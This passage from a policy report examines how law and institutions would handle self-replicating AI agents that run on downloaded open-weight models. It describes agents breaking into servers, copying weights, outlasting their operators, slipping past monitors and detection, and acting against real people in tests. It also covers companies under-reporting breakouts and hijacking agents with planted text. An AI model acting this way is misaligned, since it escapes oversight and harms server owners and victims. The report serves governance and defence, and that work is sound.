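Designation would still be difficult. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A model well behind the frontier would probably have to qualify under the alternative test of equivalent impact. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include a model's autonomy and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people can download an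 open-weight model without registering with its developer.

If the Commission did designate such a model, its developer would have to assess the risk of replication and report serious incidents. The Code's reporting deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company that hosts its model can check its records, but the developer of a downloaded model gets no record of what it does. The Code expects companies to follow police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers, and an open-weight developer might well learn about a rogue agent from these sources, after the victim had found it.

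The Code's wording also fits closed models better than open ones. It defines exfiltration as accessing or transferring weights from "their secure storage", so an agent that copies public weights has not exfiltrated anything. A break-in by the same agent could still be reportable as a cyberattack if the model counted as one with systemic risk.

### When somebody else modifies or runs the model

People often modify open-weight models, for example to remove their refusals. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this keeps most fine-tuning outside the rules.

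For Qwen3.6-27B, a third of the estimated training compute is about 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, which should be more than enough to weaken its refusals, would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, or 120,000 times less. Someone misusing the model with one graphics processor would therefore stay far below the threshold. A company that used more than a third would become a provider, but would mainly have to document its own changes and the new training data.

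The state laws are less clear about modified models. A model's total computation includes its original training run, so a lightly altered frontier model is presumably still a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold when training the model, which seems to exclude a person who only fine-tuned it. If the original model was below the threshold, ordinary fine-tuning will not bring it above the threshold.

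Running a model or writing a harness for it takes no training computation. The EU has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished applications rather than bare models, and the European Commission considers AI agents subject to both the rules for models and the rules for systems. However, the Act's duties for users apply to "deployers", who use a system under their own authority, and exclude personal, non-professional use. A rogue agent is by definition under nobody's authority. The person who launched it may have been a deployer at the start, but once that person loses control, no deployer can carry out the duties.

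It can also be unclear which regulator should act. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the amendment gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose model and application come from the same provider. An agent that combines an Alibaba model with a harness written by volunteers does not meet that condition.

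### Open licences and developers abroad

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for developers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The licence must also let people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

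These exemptions matter less for rogue agents than they seem to. None of the three duties requires testing whether a model can replicate itself, so developers of closed models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to run such tests either. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, even if their weights are public. Their main effect here is that the foreign developer of a smaller open model may have no representative in Europe for regulators to contact.

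As written, all four laws apply well beyond their own territory. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers frontier models that are developed or deployed in the state, or that operate there even in part. A frontier-scale rogue agent running on a server in Manhattan might count as operating in the state.

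The EU's rules apply once a provider places a model on the European market, and offering it for download is enough. A developer can avoid them by explicitly excluding the EU from distribution, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That exclusion won't keep the file out of Europe, and somebody launching a worm will ignore it. The EU also needs leverage to collect fines. Alibaba has foreign business to lose, but a small laboratory that publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe might never pay.

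Model size therefore does more than nationality to keep these developers outside frontier AI laws. Even if Alibaba moved to California, Qwen3.6-27B would still fall far below the state's threshold.

### China's rules

China's own rules could fill some of the gap for Alibaba and Z.ai. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of model size. Providers must deal with illegal content, protect personal data and, if their service could influence public opinion, undergo a security assessment. These duties suit chatbots run by a company. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and they do not require tests for self-replication.

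China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses the danger more directly. A national standards committee published it in September 2024, and it lists the risk that AI could acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, gives more weight to preventing loss of control and discusses risks from open-source models. However, the framework is guidance, and a company can legally publish a model without testing whether it can replicate itself.

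Binding cybersecurity rules may matter more in an outbreak. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious incidents within hours. The duty falls on the organisation whose network is affected, so it applies whether the attacker is a criminal, a frontier model or a small downloaded one. The authorities could therefore learn quickly of an outbreak inside China, but the rule gives Alibaba and Z.ai no duty towards victims in other countries.

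Chinese regulators have more direct influence over these developers than regulators in California or Brussels do. They could require replication tests before a release without first deciding whether a foreign company falls within their jurisdiction. The framework's list of dangers gives them a basis for requiring these tests, but the framework doesn't impose the requirement.

### Computer misuse law

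One reply is that frontier AI laws were never meant to deal with this problem, because hacking is already a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers and the deliberate spread of damaging code. Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibits similar conduct, including reckless damage. Neither law depends on how much computation was used to train a model, so releasing a worm built on a small open-weight model is the same offence as releasing one built on a frontier model.

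US prosecutors have already used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in a case where a program spread out of control. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that was meant to spread quietly but copied itself much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain unauthorised access, not that he intended the harm. A person who tells an agent to break into machines and then loses control of it is in a similar position.

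Someone who gives an agent a harmless goal is harder to convict. If a man tells his agent to earn money and it breaks into a server without being told to, he may have been careless, but prosecutors would struggle to show that he intended the break-in or, in Britain, knew that the access was unauthorised. A developer that published the model for ordinary use is even further removed from the break-in.

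If nobody can find out who launched the agent, criminal law becomes much less effective. The agent is not a legal person, so courts can't punish it or deter it with the threat of prison. Police can still open an investigation without a suspect, and courts can sometimes authorise action on the infected machines. In 2021 a Texas court let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of hacked email servers without telling the owners first. That operation worked against one known piece of code on machines in the United States. Stopping an agent that changes its methods and spreads through several countries would take many such orders, and the agent could keep copying itself while officials prepared them.

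Computer misuse law makes a person known to have launched a rogue agent responsible and gives the police powers to act, which is more than the frontier AI laws do for agents built on weaker models. But it does not require anyone to watch for such agents before a crime comes to light.

### Product security law

Product security law places duties on device manufacturers, so it doesn't depend on finding the attacker. Since April 2024, Britain has banned manufacturers of consumer smart devices from using default passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also provide a way to report security flaws and state how long they will issue updates.

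Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn national cybersecurity response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. From December 2027, new products must also meet security requirements, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

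These duties also apply when an agent has no operator. If a worm got into a brand of TV box through a software flaw, the manufacturer would have to report the exploitation as soon as it knew, even if nobody learned who had launched the worm or which model it used. A repair could also protect every updated box from that method of attack. An adaptive agent might find another flaw, though there would be fewer left to exploit.

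The main weakness of the new security requirements is their poor coverage of the devices that most need protection. Millions of cheap devices are already in people's homes, and the requirements generally do not apply to products sold before they take effect. An off-brand manufacturer may sell through an online marketplace, change its name and ignore a foreign regulator. The British rule also lets a manufacturer promise a very short period of updates, as long as it publishes the period.

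Product law is also less useful for securing the powerful servers that weaker agents currently need. An intruder can often get into such a server because someone chose a weak password or left login details exposed, even if the manufacturer's product is secure. The server's administrator is then responsible for fixing the problem, but may have forgotten that the server is still running.

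## Which bodies watch for rogue agents now

An administrator who has forgotten a server won't notice an agent running on it, so someone else must detect it. Government agencies, research groups, AI companies and police forces all watch for things similar to rogue agents. One of them might already perform all four of an owner's tasks (detecting, tracing, acting and answering for failure), or they might divide the tasks, as doctors, laboratories and regulators do with food poisoning. Either arrangement would contradict the premise that no other body has the duty to deal with these agents.

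### Britain's AI institute and cyber agency

AISI, the government institute behind RepliBench, has studied replication for longer than most public bodies. It describes itself as "a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology". Its staff test frontier models before developers release them, and they can download open-weight models like anyone else. But they can't see which models are running on the world's servers, and a research organisation can't order anyone to switch a server off.

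AISI's latest results suggest that agents are becoming harder to supervise. Companies now commonly have a second model read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, to block anything harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make this possible in the frontier models AISI tests. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. This mainly affects companies that run their own agents. A rogue agent has no operator to install a monitor, so defenders have to find it from outside, through its network traffic or the damage it does.

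AISI has also had to take responsibility for its own agents. It paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that most of these evaluations resumed around the start of October. By then staff had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how they design them. AISI was clearly responsible for taking these steps because it had launched the agents and could stop them.

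The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which supported that work, is Britain's main cyber defence agency and part of the intelligence service GCHQ. It helps organisations through serious attacks and runs a free service that warns them when their networks show signs of infection. Neither kind of help depends on which AI model was used or whether a human was behind the attack.

Much of the NCSC's recent work on agents is advice. In August, it urged organisations to isolate their agents, oversee them and tightly restrict their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* covers outside attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are agent harnesses designed for hacking. Advice only helps if organisations follow it, and those with forgotten servers probably haven't.

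Britain came closest to assigning the job of watching for rogue agents on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, because a major one could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The government will also look at how people can identify and report near misses. The announcement doesn't limit this work to frontier models, so it could cover a worm built on a downloaded model. But the work is still being planned and has no named unit, deadline or new powers. The legal changes under discussion would mainly protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

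### American tests and standards

The nearest American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a May presentation published by NIST (2026), CAISI describes itself as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, research and best practice on commercial AI. Its staff attack American agent products to find weaknesses, but only if the companies volunteer. They are also developing tests for agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants text that takes over someone else's agent.

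CAISI doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test an open-weight model. It downloaded several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own servers, and published an evaluation in September 2025. Agents built on one of them were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. This result measures how easily someone can hijack an agent and is little evidence of whether the agent could copy itself. But CAISI could evidently test a new open-weight model for that ability soon after its release.

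In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. A standard for agent identity would let a website check which agent it is dealing with and whom it acts for. Honest agents would benefit most, but the standard could also restrict rogue agents, which would have no valid identity. If websites and hosting companies turned away agents without one, a rogue agent would have fewer places to run, though it could still break into a badly secured server.

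The federal government's AI Action Plan also calls for adding AI to existing incident response procedures in the public and private sectors, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Raunak and Cihon's May slides are subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", which suggests that the work was still at an early stage. In June, President Trump signed an order that set up a framework for federal vetting of powerful models on national security grounds, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026).

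### What counts as a control incident

The Hugging Face breach and the incidents that followed prompted more specific guidance in October. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", and calls NIST's centre CAISSI, so CAISI appears to have been renamed to match.

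The practices run from preparation to public reporting. Developers should restrict what an agent can reach, build ways to stop it quickly, keep evidence and notify the government. They should focus particularly on any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments. A company that followed it would do all four of an owner's tasks for its own agents.

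The guidance is much less useful for agents built on downloaded models because of how it defines a control incident. An event counts only if an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise limits set by the operator.

If a vandal downloads Qwen3.6-27B, gives it a harness and tells it to spread, its spread is not a control incident, because the agent is doing as it was told. This is true even after the vandal can no longer stop it. If a hobbyist tells an agent only to earn money and it starts breaking into servers, that probably is a control incident, but the guidance is primarily for organisations with far more powerful agents. The three agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, and both agents would certainly cause cybersecurity incidents. Their victims can still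 turn to the ordinary system for handling hacking.

In the December opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is a little harsh, since under the guidance companies should coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But a reporting channel only helps victims who know which company to contact, and Alibaba cannot stop a copy of Qwen that someone else is running.

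### CISA and the White House task force

CISA is the American agency a victim would most naturally call. Its stated mission is to lead national efforts "to understand, manage, and reduce risk to our cyber and physical infrastructure", which covers damage from a rogue agent whatever model the agent uses. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to repair or disconnect a system. Since 2021 it has also been able to subpoena internet providers to identify and warn the owners of vulnerable systems in critical infrastructure. But it generally can't order a private company to clean an infected machine.

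Agents are already part of CISA's work. In early December it disclosed that AI-driven attackers had broken into government bodies and operators of essential services (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). CISA urged organisations to tighten access controls and arrange authorisation in advance, presumably so that responders can isolate a machine without waiting for permission. Speed matters, since in one case Anthropic's investigators describe, a criminal went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

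Earlier guidance dealt with the agents that organisations choose to use. In May CISA (2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to ExecutiveGov, it covers five kinds of risk, which concern privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Following such guidance should make a company less likely to lose control of its own agents, but it offers less help to a company attacked by an agent that nobody runs.

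Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 people, since the beginning of 2025. The administration's budget proposal would cut up to 766 more jobs and $707 million. CISA was also planning to hire more than 300 people, about a third of the number who had left. It had no permanent director, had not replaced its chief AI officer, and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so restoring its staff might not be enough.

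In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible role in it, and a month later the agency was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

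The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, describes two ideas under discussion. One would set national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The other would let banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The second would do more to reveal agents built on downloaded models, because the victim would report the attack and no one would need to know which model was involved.

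At the time, however, the law that supports much of this sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December. The act lets companies exchange threat intelligence with each other and the government, and shields their defensive monitoring from wiretapping and surveillance rules. Without that protection, a company that finds a strange agent on its network has a legal reason not to disclose it.

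Researchers at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, think some risks from agents "lack clearly defined ownership or liability" because they cut across several companies' systems. Their examples include agent hijacking and unexpected behaviour among groups of agents. They want CISA to help expand the forums in which organisations share information about such problems, according to the institute's *R Street highlights potential CISA role in managing 'agentic' AI deployment risks*. A rogue agent on stolen servers has an even less obvious owner, because the agents in their examples are at least run by some company.

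### Researchers and incident counts

In 2026, the non-profit METR has focused on agents inside the leading AI companies. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's conclusion that the agents of February and March could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation.

Palisade Research, which ran the replication tests on Qwen models, has also looked for AI agents on the open internet. In 2024 its researchers set up honeypots, which are decoy servers used to attract and study attackers. Each contained hidden instructions that a language model would be likely to follow but an ordinary attack script would ignore. The researchers also timed the replies, because a model usually answers faster than a person can type. In about three months they recorded more than 8.1 million hacking attempts, eight of which looked as if they might have come from AI agents.

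That is about one in a million, and agents have become far more common since. The method doesn't depend on who made the model or where it runs, so it would work on agents built on downloaded models. But it can't distinguish a rogue agent from one that a criminal controls, and an agent that ignores planted instructions would be harder to identify. A research group running honeypots also has no duty to keep them going or to act on what they catch.

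Several other groups count AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects them from news reports, and the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. Both help show which harms are growing, but they miss any agent that no journalist or victim has noticed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has come closest to counting loss of control. With funding from AISI, its researchers searched the social network X for cases of AI systems deceiving their users or ignoring instructions. They found nearly 700 from the six months to March 2026, and the rate rose about fivefold over that period. Some of the increase probably reflects growth in the number of people using agents. The method also relies on users noticing odd behaviour and posting about it, which is a more important limitation because a rogue agent has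 no user.

After the summer's breaches, the Institute for Security and Technology raised open questions about monitoring and disclosure. Disclosure matters to anyone counting incidents, and Constantin notes that AI companies often revealed breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only because outside researchers had found them first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later had to admit that incidents went further than they had first said. If companies can miss this much with complete logs of their own agents, an incident database will miss far more about agents that nobody logs.

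### What AI companies see of misuse

AI companies are much better placed to watch their own hosted models, because every request passes through their computers and they can see which account sent it. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates misuse, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, attackers had connected Claude to harnesses that searched for weaknesses, broke in and took data, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen.

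When a model is hosted, one company can detect an operation, trace it and act within days or weeks. One example is a campaign that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators had set up agents to check whether security products recognised their malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until nothing detected it. Anthropic could follow this work step by step, identify a handle that one operator used, disrupt the activity and pass intelligence to the authorities.

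Even this monitoring has gaps. In another case, criminals stole a company's keys for an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key look as if they come from a legitimate customer. An agent that copies only its instruction files and relies on a hosted model could hide in the same way.

A developer sees none of this when someone runs a downloaded copy of its model. Anthropic warns that hacking frameworks such as PentAGI, which anyone can download, reproduce much of the software that attackers used with Claude. If the Russian group had connected such a framework to a downloaded model, no company could have cut the group off.

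Anthropic also reports that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is, because individuals can now run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. This makes attacks harder to trace, since an elaborate one could come from a state, one person or an agent that its owner no longer controls.

### Sites that host models and companies that rent machines

Hugging Face and similar sites host the weights that many open-weight agents run on. Their staff can scan uploads for malicious code and remove models that break the rules. They can also see which IP addresses download a file, which could sometimes reveal an agent, since some of Palisade's agents fetched their weights from Hugging Face.

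But a popular small model can attract a million downloads a month. A rogue agent that fetched it a thousand times would account for 0.1% of the total, and most of its requests would look like those of any other cloud server. If the hosting site blocked suspicious addresses, the agent could get the weights from another site or from the machine it came from. Removing the model would inconvenience legitimate users without affecting the copies already in use.

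Cloud providers have more power because they can switch off a machine. They also know who pays for it, and they look for signs of abuse such as secret cryptocurrency mining. Some companies check a customer's identity before opening an account, and Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled with these "know your customer" checks. The checks are therefore an obstacle to an agent that wants to rent a server on its own, at least where providers apply them.

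They don't stop an agent that breaks into a server somebody else has already rented. The provider sees a paying customer with a busy machine, which looks like ordinary business. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, has a team that helps customers respond to attacks, but a customer who hasn't noticed an intruder is unlikely to ask for its help. The team's head, Robert Saul, warns in a conference programme published by NIST (2026) that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their incident response plans. His talk concerns attacks on customers' own models and agents.

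### How investigators take down a botnet

The people who dismantle botnets would probably be among the first to deal with a spreading agent. Security companies usually find a botnet by collecting the malware that infects their honeypots. They run the malware in isolation to see which servers it contacts for commands. Network operators can then look for connections to those servers in their customers' traffic and block them.

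Police and prosecutors then take the evidence to a court, which can let them seize the servers or take over the domain names that infected devices look up. Investigators often point those names at a computer of their own, known as a sinkhole. The devices then connect to the sinkhole instead of to the gang, which gives investigators a list of the infected devices' addresses. Organisations such as the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation pass these lists to national response teams and network operators, who can tell the owners.

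Kimwolf, the botnet of TV boxes and other home devices that Anthropic's researchers used in their calculations, is a recent example. Lumen, an American network operator, said in January 2026 that it had blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers belonging to Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, since October 2025. In March the US Justice Department announced that American, Canadian and German authorities had disrupted both botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. Prosecutors counted more than 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru alone. American investigators seized domains and servers, while the Canadian and German authorities targeted people suspected of running the botnets.

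This operation divided the work much as the food poisoning example did. Companies found and mapped the botnets, courts authorised the seizures, and police pursued the suspects. Seizing a few hundred servers could stop the attacks without anyone visiting three million homes, because the devices did nothing harmful without commands. Most of the devices presumably remained insecure, so another gang could take them over.

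### When there is no command server

Rogue agents can act without waiting for orders. Each copy of the Toronto worm, for example, could choose its next target, so seizing one machine would not stop the others. Defenders have faced a milder version of this problem with peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected computers pass commands to one another.

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking logins from between 500,000 and a million computers. In 2014 the FBI and its partners obtained court orders and fed the infected computers false addresses, until they communicated only with a server the investigators controlled. This worked because the computers relied on information from other infected computers. The alleged ringleader, Evgeniy Bogachev, was charged but never caught.

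Cleaning the computers took much longer than cutting them off. About six weeks after the GameOver Zeus operation began, the Justice Department reported that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%, or a little under 1% a day as a continuous rate. Copies that double every three days grow at a continuous rate of about 23% a day (26% from one day to the next), so cleaning at that pace would be more than 20 times too slow to stop them. The GameOver Zeus machines were no longer under criminal control, and owners might act faster if their machines were doing visible harm, but the gap is very large.

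Security companies and internet authorities made Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, largely harmless by blocking the domain names it used to receive orders. Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Conficker could do little with those machines once it was cut off from its makers, but an agent that carried its own model could keep using them without outside orders.

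Some methods used against botnets would still work well. An agent has to attack machines to spread, so honeypots should catch it. An analyst who captures a copy may also learn more from it than from ordinary malware, because the agent's instructions and notes are likely to be in plain language and might include a list of machines it has already entered. Antivirus signatures, which recognise known malicious files, would work less well against an agent that rewrites its tools, as the Russian group's agents did.

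Many agents would also have something like a command server, such as the machines that ran the model for weaker hosts in Toronto, or the single server that directed Anthropic's test worm. Defenders who find such a machine could stop every copy that relies on it. The agent might replace it, but powerful servers are scarcer than TV boxes and usually have owners whom defenders can reach.

A less conventional option is to hijack the agent by leaving messages where it would read them, telling it to shut down or pass the message to other copies. Anthropic reports that criminals already plant text to take over other people's OpenClaw agents, and CAISI studies the same weakness in commercial products. The method resembles the use of false addresses in the GameOver Zeus operation. It would take few resources if it worked, but nobody has shown that it can stop a spreading agent, and copies that ignored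 the message would survive. Defenders would also be causing commands to run on strangers' computers, which normally requires a court's permission.

The last step, telling owners and cleaning their machines, would become the main one. Botnet investigators have been able to skip this step more often than any other.

### Who does which task

CISA and the NCSC are responsible for helping to defend their countries against cyberattacks, including those by agents with no operator, so the premise that nobody has a duty regarding agents built on downloaded models is too strong. Police can investigate the crimes involved, and a cloud provider can switch off its own machines. Security companies would very likely find an agent that spread widely, because they already look for anything that does.

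Each of these responsibilities is limited to one country, one company's customers or a single case. Even after the summer's incidents, neither the British nor the American government has publicly given a unit the specific job of finding rogue agents and tracking all their copies until none are left. If the copies on one provider's machines disappeared while the rest kept spreading, every body involved could say it had done its part. The table shows what each body can do about an agent running on a downloaded model.

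| Body | Detect | Trace | Act | Answer for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tests what models can do; doesn't monitor the internet | No | Advises government | For its research and its own agents |
| NCSC | Warns organisations that sign up | Helps victims investigate | Advises and supports victims | For national cyber response, within Britain |
| CAISI | Tests models, including open-weight ones | No | Develops standards | For its tests and standards |
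| CISA | Receives reports from agencies and infrastructure operators | Can identify owners of some vulnerable systems | Can give orders only to federal civilian agencies | For federal and infrastructure defence |
| Super Intelligence Force | No known monitoring | No | Coordinates others | Not yet clear |
| METR and Palisade | Through occasional studies | Rarely | Publish findings | No assigned duty |
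| Incident databases and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Count what people have already reported | No | Publish findings | No assigned duty |
| AI developers' threat intelligence teams | Only if the agent also uses their hosted models | Through customer accounts | Close accounts | For their own services |
| Model hosting sites | See downloads but not use | Through download addresses, in part | Remove files but not existing copies | For their own sites |
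| Cloud providers | See signs of abuse on their own machines | Through customer records | Switch machines off | Mainly to their customers |
| Security companies and network operators | Through honeypots and traffic | Often, as far as the infected machines | Block traffic and help clean machines | To their customers |
| Police and courts | Usually after a complaint | With warrants and foreign help | Seize servers and arrest suspects | For individual cases, within their jurisdiction |

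## Whether the risk needs an owner of its own

Following one outbreak from start to finish is the easiest way to judge whether these separate responsibilities together do the job of an owner. In this invented case, company A hosts a strong model in the United States, and company B, in China, publishes the weights of a weaker one.

### One agent in three countries

On day 1, somebody uses a stolen payment card to open an account with company A. The person connects A's model to a free agent harness, tells the agent to earn money and keep itself running, and never comes back.

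On day 2, the agent guesses the password of a workstation at an architects' office in Leeds. The workstation has a powerful graphics processor for drawing buildings and is unused at night. The agent downloads B's model from a public site and runs it there. By day 6, it has done the same on a film studio's server in Ohio and a university department's server in Germany.

On day 8 the card's owner complains, and A closes the account as a case of payment fraud. The agent's three copies now work more slowly and make more mistakes, but they carry on with B's model, sending scam emails and looking for more machines.

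Nobody is required to look for this agent. A's staff may notice their model breaking into a computer and warn the authorities, but California law probably doesn't require A to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The architects may notice a slow machine, and a security company may catch the agent attacking a decoy server. B has no reason to know, because the agent's downloads look like everyone else's. Some duties begin once a victim finds out. In Britain and Germany, a firm that learns of a personal data breach must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The British regulator would then know about one office in Leeds, but would have no reason to suspect that the same intruder was also in Ohio and Germany.

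The best clue to the other two machines is also in Leeds, where the agent's files still contain its key to A's service. With that key, A could find the account and see which machines the agent entered before day 8. But A has already filed the account under card fraud and has no reason to connect it with Leeds, so an investigator has to find the key and ask for the records. A must hand them over if a court with authority over it demands them. The police may investigate, but the key will be lost if the architects wipe the machine to get back to work, which would be sensible from their point of view.

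The three owners can clean their own machines, and their customers may expect them to. The NCSC may help the architects, and CISA may advise the film studio but can't order it to do anything. B can't recall its weights. If two owners clean up and the third doesn't, the copy on the third machine can attack the other two again. No one is required to check that all three machines are clean or to look for a fourth.

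The person who launched the agent committed a crime, but nobody knows who it was. The architects may have to answer to clients whose data leaked, and A might face a lawsuit if it ignored obvious signs of misuse, but no one has to explain why the outbreak as a whole lasted so long.

### When an owner appears

Suppose the police do know who launched the agent, because she boasted about it online. They can arrest her, and she can be held responsible for the harm. Her computer may also hold the agent's original instructions and account details, which would make tracing easier. But she lost contact with the copies on day 1 and can't switch them off, so someone still has to find and clean the machines.

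If the agent had rented three cloud servers instead of breaking into other people's, each provider would know which account was paying and could shut the server down within minutes. Shared payment details might also connect the three accounts. The providers would still need a reason to investigate.

The change is greatest if the agent never installs B's model. When A closes the account on day 8, all three copies stop at once and the outbreak ends, even though A's staff think they are only dealing with a stolen card.

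The risk's owner is easiest to identify when the agent depends on something that one organisation can switch off. An agent that runs downloaded weights on stolen machines depends on neither a model provider nor a cloud provider. Finding the person responsible helps with punishment and tracing but doesn't restore the ability to shut the agent down.

### The case for a dedicated owner

Most of the organisations in the Leeds case do competent work. A closes a fraudulent account, and the architects clean an infected machine, but nobody recognises that the two events are connected. A dedicated owner would have to make that connection and keep the case open until no copies of the agent were left.

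Companies and police forces disrupted the Kimwolf botnet without a dedicated botnet agency, but seizing its command servers was enough to stop the attacks. If a rogue agent has no such servers, somebody has to follow up every machine. Voluntary cooperation works much less well for long, dull work spread across several countries.

Timing strengthens the argument, because a team that can contain 100 copies may be unable to keep up with 200. The options for a very late response are terrible. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might use against an AI that had spread worldwide: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. None looked reliable. The study concerned a far more capable AI than B's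 model, so it is little guide to how bad this outbreak could get, but a longer delay would make this one worse too.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes. The mildest consists of closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using AI as a countermeasure. The next includes shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the last extends to power supplies. Gruetzemacher expects that, without significant regulation, only AI developers will be able to stop an AI that deliberately resists control while the mildest measures are still enough. But a developer can't stop an agent running on downloaded weights, which would leave nobody able to stop it at that stage.

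A dedicated owner could also count outbreaks. The closest existing effort, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory, is still a prototype and would miss agents that have no users. The absence of documented cases is reassuring only if somebody would have documented any that occurred. If the public learns of just one small outbreak in ten, there could have been five outbreaks and still a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that the public had heard of none of them.

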